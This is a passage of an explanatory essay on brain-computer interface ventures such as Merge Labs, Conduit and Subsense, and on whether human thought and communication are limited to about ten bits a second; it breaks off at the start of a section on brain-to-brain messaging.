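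The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* reported that the Financial Times put Merge Labs' valuation at $850 million in August 2025. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Brain Chip Venture Is Mulling Gene Therapy Approach* quotes a Bloomberg report that journalists asked Altman about the venture at a dinner that month. He replied, "We have not done that deal yet," and added that he would like to.

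### OpenAI's investment and Altman's two roles

Altman was on both sides of the deal that followed, as chief executive of OpenAI, which invested, and as a co-founder of Merge Labs. Dazed reported that OpenAI made the largest single investment. The amount is unknown, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*.

OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists Altman among the founders "in a personal capacity". There is still a conflict of interest, because OpenAI's money and reputation help a company that its own chief executive co-founded. The announcement doesn't explain who at OpenAI approved the investment or whether Altman took part in the decision.

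OpenAI explains its investment by arguing that technology becomes more powerful and useful whenever people gain a more direct way to express what they want, and it expects brain interfaces to let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI". It also plans to work with Merge on AI models for scientific research, which it hopes will speed up the bioengineering, neuroscience and device design. These are plausible commercial reasons for a company whose customers mostly type or talk to its products. None of them concerns protecting people from AI, and they depend on the interface being more convenient than typing or talking.

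### How the ultrasound interface would work

Merge has disclosed only an outline of its first approach, which has four steps:

1. Neurons acquire a protein that acts as a "molecular reporter". Merge has not said how the protein would get there, but the likeliest route is a gene therapy that gives neurons the instructions for making it.
2. When a neuron's activity changes, the protein alters the way the cell responds to ultrasound.
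3. A device sends ultrasound into the brain and records the echoes.
4. AI models work out from the echoes what the person is perceiving or trying to do.

Neuroscientists already use fluorescent proteins to make active neurons light up in animals, and Shapiro told Core Memory that his laboratory has been developing the ultrasound equivalent. Ultrasound can travel many centimetres and cover almost the whole brain, whereas electrodes detect only nearby neurons, and the most aggressive current implants go a few millimetres deep.

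Ultrasound can detect brain activity without any added protein, but only indirectly. The sound scatters off moving red blood cells, so it tracks blood flow, as Kernel's headset does, and blood flow lags behind neural activity. Norman expects the reporter proteins to show what cells are doing "with much higher fidelity than ultrasound by itself", which would combine a scanner's broad coverage with an electrode's speed.

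He puts the resolution of ultrasound at 100 microns, a tenth of a millimetre. Urban used a figure of 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of cortex, which would put about 40 in a cube 100 microns on each side. Merge could reach many more neurons than Neuralink does and still be unable to tell one from its neighbours. It might reduce the problem by putting the protein in only some types of neuron, but it would then record from fewer neurons.

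Merge may also want to write to the brain. *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms* (Rice, 2025) describes a technique that uses gene delivery to make cells controllable by focused ultrasound. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Merge was considering an implanted ultrasound device that would both detect and modulate activity in genetically modified cells. At the launch, Shapiro said only that ultrasound could "potentially" modulate the brain.

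### Which parts exist

The best-established part is reading blood flow with ultrasound when the skull doesn't block it. Researchers have done this in monkeys. The Stanford neuroscientist Krishna Shenoy, who was not involved, said their study would put ultrasound "on the map" as a brain-machine interface technique, according to Freethink's *AI uses sound waves to read the minds of monkeys*. Forest has imaged patients' brains much deeper than electrodes reach.

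An intact skull makes the task much harder because imaging through bone loses resolution, as Buntz (2025) points out in *Altman’s rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*. Another start-up, Aleph, has made some progress. Its *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents a three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the skull. Aleph's engineers infused tiny gas bubbles into the blood for four minutes. The bubbles reflect sound strongly, and software can locate the centre of each one to within a distance much smaller than ultrasound can normally resolve. The image shows in detail where blood runs, but it doesn't record what the person was thinking. Aleph hopes to image the brain without bubbles, and acknowledges that it would then lose this way of sharpening the picture.

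The protein half of Merge's plan is further from use in people. According to Core Memory, when the company launched, no gene therapy could spread widely enough across the brain, and making enough of one for a single adult would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. At $300,000 a person, all the money Merge has raised would pay for doses for 840 people. Gene therapy also has safety risks that a healthy person might reasonably fear as much as surgery. Merge needs a smaller and more powerful ultrasound device too.

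The first version of Merge's device might still require surgery. Core Memory reported that it might sit on the dura, the membrane between the brain and the skull, and that an external version might come "one day". Merge has promised to avoid implants in brain tissue, but it could keep that promise and still open the skull.

BCI Intel's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, an entry in an online tracker of such devices, classes Merge's project as pre-clinical research with no published human data. Will Biederman, another co-founder of Forest, has started a competitor, Bridge Neurotech, which raised $13.5 million to read the brain through the skull with ultrasound and AI. *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Bridge was enrolling healthy adults in its first human study, along with people who have certain synthetic implants in place of part of the skull. Participants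 do simple tasks while the device measures their brain activity. Bridge's approach relies on blood flow, so it could reach healthy users sooner than one that also needs a new gene therapy.

### From rival species to "bandwidth" and "agency"

The case for Merge no longer includes the conflict between species that worried Altman in 2017. OpenAI describes Merge's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". The launch statement treats AI as something to use and enjoy. Chowdhry (2026), in *Merge Labs*, summarises it as promising to restore lost abilities, support healthier brain states, bring people closer to each other and expand creativity alongside AI.

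"Bandwidth" is now central, though the essay never discussed it. Merge promises improvements of several orders of magnitude but gives no figure in bits per second. Shapiro ties bandwidth to reaching more neurons, which would increase the raw data a device records, whereas OpenAI is interested in how directly people can express what they want, which depends on usable messages. Recording more raw data doesn't guarantee more usable messages, as Neuralink's experience with its electrodes has already shown.

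If "agency" is an answer to Altman's old complaint that phones and social media feeds controlled people, a brain interface is an odd remedy. Social media companies use what people click and how long they watch to hold their attention, and brain activity data could reveal far more about what affects them. Merge has said its technology must preserve privacy, but Chowdhry notes that the announcement gave no details of technical safeguards or governance.

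OpenAI also expects AI to "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals". The software has to guess more when the signal is noisier. A person whose computer acts on a wrong guess has less agency than one who typed a command. Merge could reduce this risk by asking users to confirm important actions, though each confirmation would use up some of the time the interface saved.

### What Altman and Blania want from the device

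At the August 2025 dinner, Altman said he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond. According to Buntz, he added, "Maybe I want read-only." He had also been telling Core Memory's journalist for at least three years that he was looking for an external device. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* also described the aim as connecting minds and computers without surgery.

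This is much less ambitious than the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge that he said in 2016 he would love. A read-only device could still expose someone's thoughts, but it could not insert new ones, which was the danger that scared Urban most. It would speed up only the person's half of the conversation, since ChatGPT's reply would still have to reach them through their eyes or ears.

Blania has a grander reason. He believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, might come very soon. He told Core Memory that people would have to find a way to use such systems to become more imaginative and creative and to understand things better. He came to see a device that helps with this as "equally important as AGI itself because it makes this technology meaningful to us".

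His worry is easy to share. If AI makes discoveries that nobody can follow, people may benefit from them but feel that the achievement has little to do with them. But understanding a discovery is slow because a person has to learn the ideas it depends on. Reading that person's brain activity would help only indirectly, for instance by showing an AI tutor where they were confused. Nor would Altman's read-only device widen someone's "experience of the world and the universe", as Blania hopes, since that would presumably require writing to the brain.

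Merge's device may also arrive long after AGI. Blania said the work would "probably take many years", and the launch statement asks people to "think in decades rather than years". Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'* reported a similar assessment from Nature, that the technology would take decades to develop. If AGI arrives as soon as Blania expected, people will have to find meaning without his device for a long time. Merge's founders say they will try to shorten the schedule, and AI might help them.

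Like its rivals, Merge intends to begin with patients, a nearer goal that doesn't depend on this race. Norman argues that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", because a technology that restores a lost function can eventually create a new one. The engineering may well be continuous, but the balance of risk and benefit changes when the user is healthy.

### Conduit and thought-to-text

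Conduit wants to avoid both surgery and gene therapy. The San Francisco start-up says it collected about 10,000 hours of brain recordings from thousands of people in six months, according to *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans* in Tom's Hardware. Participants sat in small booths in a basement studio and spoke or typed to an AI model for two hours at a time. They wore four-pound headsets that combined electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, with near-infrared measurements of blood oxygen and other sensors. Conduit's models are meant to predict the meaning of what a person is about to say or type from the brain activity in the preceding seconds.

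In July 2026 the researcher Naomi Bashkansky resigned from OpenAI and joined Conduit the next day. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) says she joined for the company's "audacious vision", its people and the enjoyable problems. She expects thought to become the main way people talk to AI within a couple of years, and she wants AI to be a "natural, joyful extension" of its user instead of a brilliant colleague the user struggles to keep up with. She likes this future because AI would empower people "rather than replacing us".

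In her post, she quotes Musk's claim that AI would not be "other" once humans were in a tight symbiosis with it, and says the Wait But Why article containing the claim inspired one of Conduit's founders to enter the field. She also quotes Altman's passage about two species in conflict, which Merge Labs no longer uses.

Bashkansky's main technical evidence is a trend. Conduit represents the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers and trains its model to predict that list from brain activity. It scores each prediction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. She reports that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the hours of training data:

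similarity ≈ a + b × log₁₀(hours)

Here a and b are constants, so each tenfold increase in data adds the same amount, b. Going from 10,000 hours to 100,000 would improve the score by only as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000 did. At Conduit's original pace, collecting the extra 90,000 hours would take four and a half years. The company could shorten that by running more booths, and it has already cut the cost of each usable hour by about 40%. The line must eventually flatten, because the similarity can't exceed 1.

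A trend shows how quickly a model is improving but doesn't measure how often it is right. Similar meaning may not be enough, either. "Send the draft to Anna" and "don't send the draft to Anna" share most of their meaning, but an AI agent that confused them could do real damage.

*From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports that Meta's system, Brain2Qwerty v2, got 61% of words right on a comparable task, against 8% for other methods that don't require surgery. For the best volunteer, it got 78% right. Meta trained the system on about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers, each of whom typed for ten hours while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields produced by their brain activity. Meta, too, found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, which makes Conduit's trend more believable.

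This is rapid progress. Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones had reported in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* that the field's earlier methods had not beaten chance on standard measures. But Meta's volunteers were moving their fingers to type words they had already chosen, and Card and colleagues' implant gets more than 99% of words right when its user copies sentences. Conduit is attempting something harder, with sensors people could eventually wear all day.

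Bashkansky argues that decoding doesn't need to be perfect. She compares brain signals to a weak GPS reading in a city, which becomes useful once software combines it with a map and a route. In her comparison, a language model and the context of the person's work supply the map. This is a sensible way to build a product, but it makes the product harder to evaluate, because a good language model can often guess what someone wants from the document on the screen. To show that the headset contributes, Conduit would have to compare its results with the same model's guesses without any brain data.

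Her picture of 2027 goes well beyond the data Conduit has collected. She imagines wearing a band while she reviews an AI agent's work. A graph confuses her and a paragraph annoys her, and every ten seconds the software turns her reactions into instructions and sends them. Later, while making coffee, she briefly thinks about a lunch the next day, and an agent updates a chart for it. Participants in the basement studio composed messages they meant to send. Stray annoyance is a different kind of signal because people often decide not to act on it. Speaking and typing give them a moment to decide, but the software in her example would send the instructions automatically.

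The later scenes are more speculative. Bashkansky suggests that by 2030, AI companies will train models to receive Conduit's encoded thoughts without translating them into text, and Conduit will have begun work on implants and on writing to the brain. She predicts that by 2035 an AI will feel like "a sixth sense and another limb". She calls her scenes optimistic but highly plausible. While the first scene depends on better decoding, the last requires technology for writing to the brain, which Conduit has not yet started to build.

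### Subsense and nanoparticles through the nose

Subsense, which is four years old and has raised $27 million, has demonstrated the least of the three. It proposes to deliver electrically charged nanoparticles to the brain with something like an allergy spray. A cap containing magnetic coils would then control the particles to stimulate neurons in chosen areas or read their activity. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reported that the company was testing separate elements of the technology and running some experiments on mice. The cap it displayed in September was a non-working mock-up. Subsense hopes to treat patients first and sell a consumer product later.

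At the same event, the company introduced its adviser on product and vision, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted that people will connect their brains to the cloud. Kurzweil said the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain, and that phones and other external devices slow people's access to AI. Musk makes the same point less gently when he complains about the "tiny straw". Investors can take Kurzweil's support as a sign that the idea fits an influential forecast, but it is not evidence that the particles will work.

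For that, Subsense would have to show that enough of the particles reach the brain from the nose, settle near the right neurons and produce a signal the cap can detect. It would also have to show that they do no harm over many years. Oreskovic calls the method non-surgical "though still quite invasive", which is fair, since a user who changed their mind could take off the cap but would still have the particles in their brain.

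## How many bits a second people and implants can send

Founders who disagree about surgery and timing mostly agree that people send information to machines too slowly and that a brain link would make them far faster. Measurements support the claim that people are too slow, and implants already make people who are paralysed far faster. For people who can talk and type, the best implants of 2026 are competitive with a mouse and slower than speech. Some neuroscientists also argue that no implant could go much faster than speech, because thinking itself is slow.

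A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely items takes three such answers, so it carries three bits, and picking one of 1,024 carries ten. A more predictable answer carries less information, so a customer who orders coffee every morning tells the waiter almost nothing by ordering it again.

### The meanings of bandwidth

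Sampling each of the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's N1 implant 20,000 times a second, at 10 bits a sample, produces

1,024 × 20,000 × 10 = 204,800,000 bits a second

A person steering a cursor with those signals sends about ten bits a second, so roughly 20 million raw bits go in for each usable bit that comes out. The voltage at an electrode includes electrical noise and the activity of cells unrelated to the movement, and samples taken 50 millionths of a second apart largely repeat one another, so very little of the difference is lost thought.

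Card and colleagues' speech implant reduces its data just as sharply. Each second, its 256 electrodes supply about 7.7 million voltage readings, which software reduces to 25,600 numbers, and the system produces about one word from these.

Companies also use bits per second to measure how much a decoder can work out about the brain from the signals. Paradromics reports more than 200 bits a second for its Connexus implant with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and more than 100 with a delay of 11 milliseconds. It says this is 10 to 20 times what the BrainGate and Neuralink trials have demonstrated. That doesn't mean a Paradromics user could send messages 10 to 20 times as fast, because the company's benchmark counts information the device collected, while a cursor score counts targets a person chose and hit. The company is right to publish the delay. Two implants that produce the same number of words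 a minute can feel very different in conversation if one responds late, and an edited video can hide the lag.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes the capacity of the interface, the brain states that software can decode, and the information that a person can actually use, confirm and express. Jiang calls the assumption that all three grow together the "BCI I/O myth". More electrodes help at first because they reduce errors and repeated attempts. After that, how quickly the person forms and approves the next intention matters more, and extra electrodes don't obviously change that. When a person tells an AI what to do, only the information they confirm counts.

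### Scoring a cursor

Researchers often score cursor control with the achieved bit rate:

B = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − incorrect) / time

N is the number of targets on the screen, and the time is in seconds. The logarithm gives the number of bits in each selection. The formula subtracts one target because it treats one as a delete key, which corrects a message without adding to it. Each wrong selection cancels a right one because the user would need another selection to undo it.

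Neuralink's participants play Webgrid, a game in which the player clicks whichever square of a grid lights up. Suppose the grid has 900 squares and a player makes 50 more correct selections than wrong ones in a minute. The logarithm of 899 to base 2 is about 9.81, so

B = 9.81 × 50 / 60 ≈ 8.2 bits a second

Clicking twice as fast doubles a player's score, but quadrupling the grid to 3,600 squares adds only two bits to each selection, about 20%, and the smaller squares are harder to hit. Musk's forecast of perhaps a megabit a second by 2029 would require more than 100,000 correct clicks every second on the 900-square grid. No cursor will reach that rate, so the forecast depends on some other way of sending information that nobody has yet demonstrated.

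Cursor scores have still risen quickly. In August 2024 Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Neuralink's first patient had doubled the previous world record. In October 2026 the company announced that a participant had reached 11.32 bits a second. Jin reported the score along with the claim that it beats most people without motor impairments. On a 900-square grid, that score would take about 69 net correct selections a minute. Practised mouse users may be faster, but the result is remarkable for someone who cannot move their hands.

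Comparing scores between laboratories is harder, as Antipov notes, because they set different tasks and count in different ways. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, for example, puts an ordinary mouse at 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second and the Brainfingers device, which requires no surgery, at 0.3 to 0.5. Set beside those figures, Neuralink's record looks like twice the speed of a mouse. But that experiment measured throughput, which gives more credit for targets that are small or far away. In a common version, the bits for one movement are

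log₂(distance / width + 1)

In a Fitts's law test, a target 15 times its own width away counts as four bits, so reaching it in 0.8 seconds scores five bits a second. Webgrid gives the same number of bits for a neighbouring square as for one across the screen. The same person with the same mouse would get different scores on the two tests, so a fair comparison between an implant and a hand has to use the same test for both.

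Throughput as a measure comes from the psychologist Paul Fitts, who was following up an experiment on decisions. According to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, W.E. Hick found in 1952 that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of choices. Each doubling of the options adds the same delay, so people gain information at a steady rate however many options they face. Fitts found a similarly steady rate for aimed movements. Hick's result suggests a limit on what a better cursor can achieve. Neuralink's jumping cursor saves the time a hand would spend moving a mouse, but the user still has to see the target and decide on it.

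### Speech implants in words and bits

To compare speech with clicks, researchers have to convert words into bits, and the answer depends on how predictable they take language to be. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that each character of English adds only about one bit, because readers can guess so much of what comes next. They count five characters to a word. For an advanced typist at 120 words a minute, or two a second, this gives

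2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second

A typing rate of 10 bits a second amounts to choosing among roughly 1,000 strings of letters that the typist might produce in the next second, according to an interview in The Transmitter. Typists rely on the predictability of English, since their speed drops steeply when they copy random letters.

Clear narration at 160 words a minute carries about 13 bits a second by this method. Coupé and colleagues' 2019 measurements of 17 languages, which Zheng and Meister include in their table, gave 39. Much of the gap arises because Coupé's team predicted each syllable only from the one before it, whereas Shannon's estimate uses much longer stretches of text, which make more of the message predictable. The number of bits in a sentence depends on how much of it the receiver could have guessed, so the table below gives two conversions, at five and at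 ten bits a word.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second at 5 bits a word | Bits a second at 10 bits a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Card and colleagues' speech implant, home use | 56 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Stanford speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 | 10.3 |
| Neuralink speech implant, first week, 2026 | 75 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) implant, 2023 | 78 | 6.5 | 13 |
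| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 | 20 |
| Clear narration | 160 | 13.3 | 26.7 |

The handwriting, typing and narration speeds come from Zheng and Meister. The speeds for the Stanford, UCSF and Neuralink implants come from an October 2026 article in Huxiu, a Chinese business and technology outlet.

These rates ignore mistakes, and counting them changes the ranking. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, the Stanford system got 23.8% of words wrong and Neuralink's got 5.8%. If each wrong word cancelled a right one, as in the cursor score, Stanford's rate would fall from 62 words a minute to about 32, and Neuralink's from 75 to about 66. Neuralink's result covers one person's first week, and the company has not said whether 75 was an average or a peak. Huxiu's writer therefore finds Card and colleagues' slower system more impressive, because its user has relied on it at home for 19 months.

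That man's record also shows how little of a day people spend transmitting. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had produced two million words. Over his 3,800 hours of use, that is about nine words a minute, compared with the 56 he averages while speaking. He presumably spent the rest of the time listening, thinking, pausing and moving the cursor. A decoder twice as fast would not give him twice as much to say, but it would let him finish each sentence sooner, which matters a great deal in conversation.

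Implants for text became about four times as fast between 2021 and 2026, and there is no obvious reason for progress to stop at 78 words a minute. There is reason to expect it to slow near the speed of speech, because current speech implants decode a person's attempts to talk and can't produce words faster than those attempts. In January 2024 Musk set a higher goal, that someone like Stephen Hawking should communicate faster than "a speed typist or auctioneer" (Fortune, 2024). The fastest implant in the table reaches about two-thirds of the typist's speed. Communicating faster than the auctioneer would require a different kind of brain signal, one that a person could produce more quickly than words.

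### Musk's figures for human speed

Musk has given three figures for human communication: ten bits a second, less than one, and about 100. The first, from 2017, is the same as the rate Zheng and Meister give for a typist.

The second, from 2024, is an average over a whole day, and his reasoning for it was loose. He pointed out that a day has 86,400 seconds and that nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in a day, and concluded that the average must be below one bit a second. A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one, and it normally carries more than one bit. A better estimate starts from about 16,000 spoken words a day. At ten bits a word,

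16,000 × 10 / 86,400 ≈ 1.9 bits a second

At Zheng and Meister's five bits a word, the result is 0.9 bits a second, so Musk's conclusion holds on the lower estimate. But a daily average includes sleep, meals and other times when people aren't talking. Those silences are the main reason it is low, and a faster channel wouldn't necessarily make people communicate for more of the day.

Musk's third figure, a peak of about 100 bits a second, appeared in 每日经济新闻's report of his September 2026 interview. It is higher than Coupé's figure of 39 for speech and at least twice the highest figure in Zheng and Meister's table. It also weakens his case, because the faster people can already send information, the less an implant would add.

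He compared that peak with computers exchanging trillions of bits a second, which mixes two meanings of bandwidth. The computers' figure is for all data, useful or not, while the human figure is only for the content of messages. Measured as data, speech has a much higher rate. A single-channel recording at compact-disc quality takes 16 bits for each of 44,100 samples a second, or about 706,000 bits a second. That is already close to the megabit a second that Musk hoped implants would reach, and a video call can exceed it. Some of that data is useful, since a voice conveys mood and emphasis as well as words, but most of it gives the listener no new information.

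At ten bits a word, a megabit a second would be 100,000 words a second, or about a novel every second. If Musk meant that people would send messages at this rate, the mind would have to work far faster than anyone has observed. Otherwise, most of the stream would have to be something other than deliberate messages.

### Zheng and Meister's case that thought is slow

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that thought is slow too. If fingers and mouths caused the delay, people should be much faster at tasks that need little movement. Zheng and Meister looked for such tasks in sport and in the laboratory and found similar rates in most.

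"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" uses blindfold speedcubing as an example. A contestant studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In a record of 12.78 seconds, the contestant spent about 5.5 seconds looking, which is a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Solving the cube took slightly longer than looking at it. If the hands were the limit, a contestant could memorise the cube at a glance and spend nearly all the time turning it.

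Memory contests test whether short-term storage limits the rate. One champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds and had to remember it for five minutes. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the rate was 17.7 bits a second. Another champion memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, a rate of 4.9 bits a second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft manage about ten bits a second, and top Tetris players about seven.

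Ten bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The rates in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 to 50 bits a second, a tenfold spread, with reading at 28 to 45 and recognising objects at 30 to 50. They can accept that spread because the gap they want to explain is much larger. They estimate that a single neuron can transmit about ten bits a second, as much as they attribute to a whole person, and the brain has tens of billions of neurons.

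Zheng and Meister's best clue is that people think about one thing at a time. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would give them a huge advantage. A party guest can follow any one of several conversations but not all of them. Zheng and Meister suggest that the first brains evolved to steer an animal towards food, and an animal in one place can take only one path. They admit that this doesn't explain the mechanism that limits a modern brain. Meister told Scientific American that if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, the discrepancy would not be as big.

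Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that speech holds back much faster thought. Because a person could do or think any of about 1,000 things in the next second, it feels as if all of them were happening at once. In practice, a person does or thinks only one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits a second, a rate a telephone could handle. When Caltech announced the research, it drew the same conclusion about neural interfaces in general. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

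If they are right, Musk has misidentified the bottleneck. An implant could replace a damaged route out of the brain and perhaps save some of the time muscles take to move, but the user's speed of thought would still limit how fast it could send information, as it does with a keyboard.

### Objections to the ten-bit limit

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. People stand, walk and recover from stumbles without deliberating, and he told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals involved would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He later published a reply with the neuroscientist Andrew Pruszynski. Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, estimates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that keeping one's posture alone requires about 465 bits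 a second.

This is a good objection to any claim that the whole brain works at ten bits a second. It matters to someone who wants an implant to drive a robotic leg, which has to balance as well as move in the right direction. It does much less to support the case for merging with AI, because the corrections a person's ankles make to keep balance carry very little information about what that person wants from a chatbot. Sauerbrei thought the argument for ten bits a second was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, the kind that communication involves.

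Paradromics has a commercial interest in the dispute because it promotes implants with high data rates. If ten bits a second were all anyone needed, a customer might reasonably prefer a voice interface that required no surgery. The company questions whether ten bits captures everything, but its implants could be worth having even if it does. A decoder may need hundreds of bits of information about the brain to deliver ten reliable bits of message, much as a listener in a noisy room needs to hear a sentence several times. That is a strong argument for more electrodes in a medical device, where a wrong word can be serious, but the extra electrodes would not make the user faster. Angle himself doubts that input and output are what hold people back.

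A more basic problem, Jiang argues, is that every estimate in the debate comes from people using ordinary senses and an ordinary body on a task with fixed rules. A faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist without showing up in any of these estimates. The speedcubing example only partly addresses this problem, because the contestant still had to look at the cube and memorize it. Jiang considers the speed of such a stream an open empirical question.

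Jiang nevertheless expects the gains to be modest, partly for evolutionary reasons. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their main rhythms have similar frequencies. One proposed explanation is that brains have to keep time with muscles, whose basic proteins are much the same across mammals. If so, brains would not have needed to form intentions thousands of times faster than bodies could act on them. The argument is suggestive, but it can't establish a limit in bits per second, because a rhythm's frequency doesn't determine how much information each cycle carries.

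An implant may eventually settle the question. If a practised user could make and confirm deliberate choices at 100 bits a second, Zheng and Meister would be wrong about the limit on human output. Neuralink's score of 11.32 bits a second is well within their range, but this is only weak support for them so far, because today's devices record from a tiny part of the motor cortex and may themselves be limiting the speed. Scores from the next few years will be more informative, particularly if users stop getting faster as the hardware improves.

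The advocates' own evidence doesn't support a much higher rate. The chart by Moran Cerf that Urban printed in Wait But Why puts thinking at 30 bits a second. That is three times the typist's rate and a little over twice the 13 bits a second of narration. It is lower than Coupé's figure for speech, though the methods differ too much for an exact comparison. Writing three times as fast would be valuable, and many people would pay for it if it didn't require surgery. But Merge Labs promises improvements of several orders of magnitude, and Musk worries that people seem as slow as trees to an AI. Going from ten bits a second to 30 would barely narrow the gap with a machine that exchanges a trillion.

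### Getting more from each bit

A user can send more words without thinking faster if the receiving software predicts what they want to say. Suppose an AI assistant drafts eight possible replies to an e-mail, each 40 words long, and the user picks one in four seconds. The words go out at 600 a minute, but the user contributes only three bits, or 0.75 bits a second.

Musk told Fridman something similar when he compared memes to data compression: a listener who already has the "idea template" needs only a small addition to understand a great deal. Jiang says the same of ordinary conversation, where a few words can call up a large body of shared knowledge. Both remarks fit Zheng and Meister's low numbers, because ten bits a second can convey a lot when the recipient knows the speaker, the language and the situation. Zheng and Meister's example is a paralysed person with a robotic exoskeleton,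 who could say "Siri: sip beer" and leave the machine to work out the movements.

An AI model that knows its user's work can provide this kind of gain through a keyboard or a microphone. An implant might add to it by detecting which draft the user prefers before they select it. Jiang calls a high-bandwidth implant a "side-channel probe" because it picks up things the user never chose to send, such as fatigue, attention and half-formed words. These could improve the model's guesses. But the brain may have several candidate words active at once, and a person can prepare an action and then cancel it, so the user still has to confirm what they meant, and has more to confirm as the software reads more.

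### What people take in

Traffic in the other direction looks completely different at first. One of the eye's cone cells can transmit about 270 bits a second, and each eye has six million of them, which comes to 1.6 billion bits a second. The retina compresses this before passing it on. A million nerve fibres leave the eye, each firing at most about 50 times a second on average, and each pulse carries about two bits:

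1,000,000 × 50 × 2 = 100 million bits a second

People take in far more data than they put out. The 2026 paper *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* uses Zheng and Meister's figures to describe the brain as both very quick and very slow. Zheng and Meister calculate that a typist uses about one bit in every 100 million that the senses collect. As with implants, the large figure for the senses measures raw data. People take in information they can understand and act on at about 13 bits a second by listening and 28 to 45 by reading.

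People can exceed those rates somewhat. Musk told Fridman that he usually plays podcasts at one and a half times normal speed, and at double speed when he is paying attention. Doubling 13 bits a second gives 26, close to the bottom of the range for reading. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that the person receiving the signals would need an implant too, to absorb them fast enough, and had asked Fridman to imagine communicating clearly at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the normal rate. His podcast listening is evidence that people can understand speech at twice the normal rate. To reach the higher rates, the implant would have to speed up understanding as well as delivery, and Musk didn't explain how it would.

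Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who learned at ten bits a second for 100 years, without ever sleeping, would learn about 30 billion bits, or less than four gigabytes. At a megabit a second, a wire could deliver that much to a brain in under nine hours, but the brain would not necessarily have learned it. Jiang gives the example of a pianist, whose skill depends on the shape of the hands, the control of the muscles and years of correcting errors by ear. Copying a pattern of activity from the pianist's cortex into another person's would therefore not produce a second pianist. Stimulation might still help people learn faster by giving them better feedback as they practise.

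Raw data does have value when an implant restores a lost sense. Zheng and Meister suggest that a blind person could do without a visual implant if a computer described the important parts of the scene aloud, which needs only a few bits a second. That would help someone cross a room or find a friend, but it would not let them see the friend's face, which many people would want even if it changed nothing they did. This is a good reason to build such implants to carry as much data as they can.

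A sighted person who asks an AI a question can already receive the answer through a million nerve fibres in each eye, about 1,000 times as many as the N1 has electrodes. A screen can show text, diagrams or video faster than anyone can follow. An implant would improve on a screen only if its signal gave the user something they could not get by looking.

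## Whether thoughts could pass between brains without language

Even if people can't think much faster than they talk, a brain link might carry something that talk leaves out. Musk hoped that implants would let two people exchange ideas without first compressing them into words. In Wait But Why, Urban compares words to buckets. Someone who calls a horror film "creepy" puts a particular impression in the same bucket as many others, and the listener has to guess at the original from memories of other films. Musk gave the example of a bouquet of flowers, which he could picture clearly but would need many words to describe even roughly. He called this direct exchange of ideas "consensual telepathy" and admitted that it was hard to imagine.

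Passing thoughts between brains without language would require thoughts to exist in the brain in a form separable from words. The two brains would have to share a code for those thoughts, or software would have to translate between their codes. A device would then have to write the result into the second brain precisely enough for the receiver to have the thought. There is some encouraging evidence on the first two requirements, nearly all of it from reading brain activity. Attempts at the third have mostly produced twitches, flashes of light and cues that the receiver had to learn.

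### Messages between human brains

In *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (2014), Rao, Stocco and colleagues linked three pairs of people at the University of Washington. The sender in each pair watched a computer game in which a cannon had to shoot down rockets and spare supply planes. The sender had no fire button and instead imagined moving the right hand. Electrodes on the scalp detected the change in brain rhythm, and a computer passed a signal to a building about a mile away. There, transcranial magnetic stimulation of the receiver's motor cortex made their hand jerk and hit a touchpad. The receiver faced a blank wall and listened to music or an audiobook.

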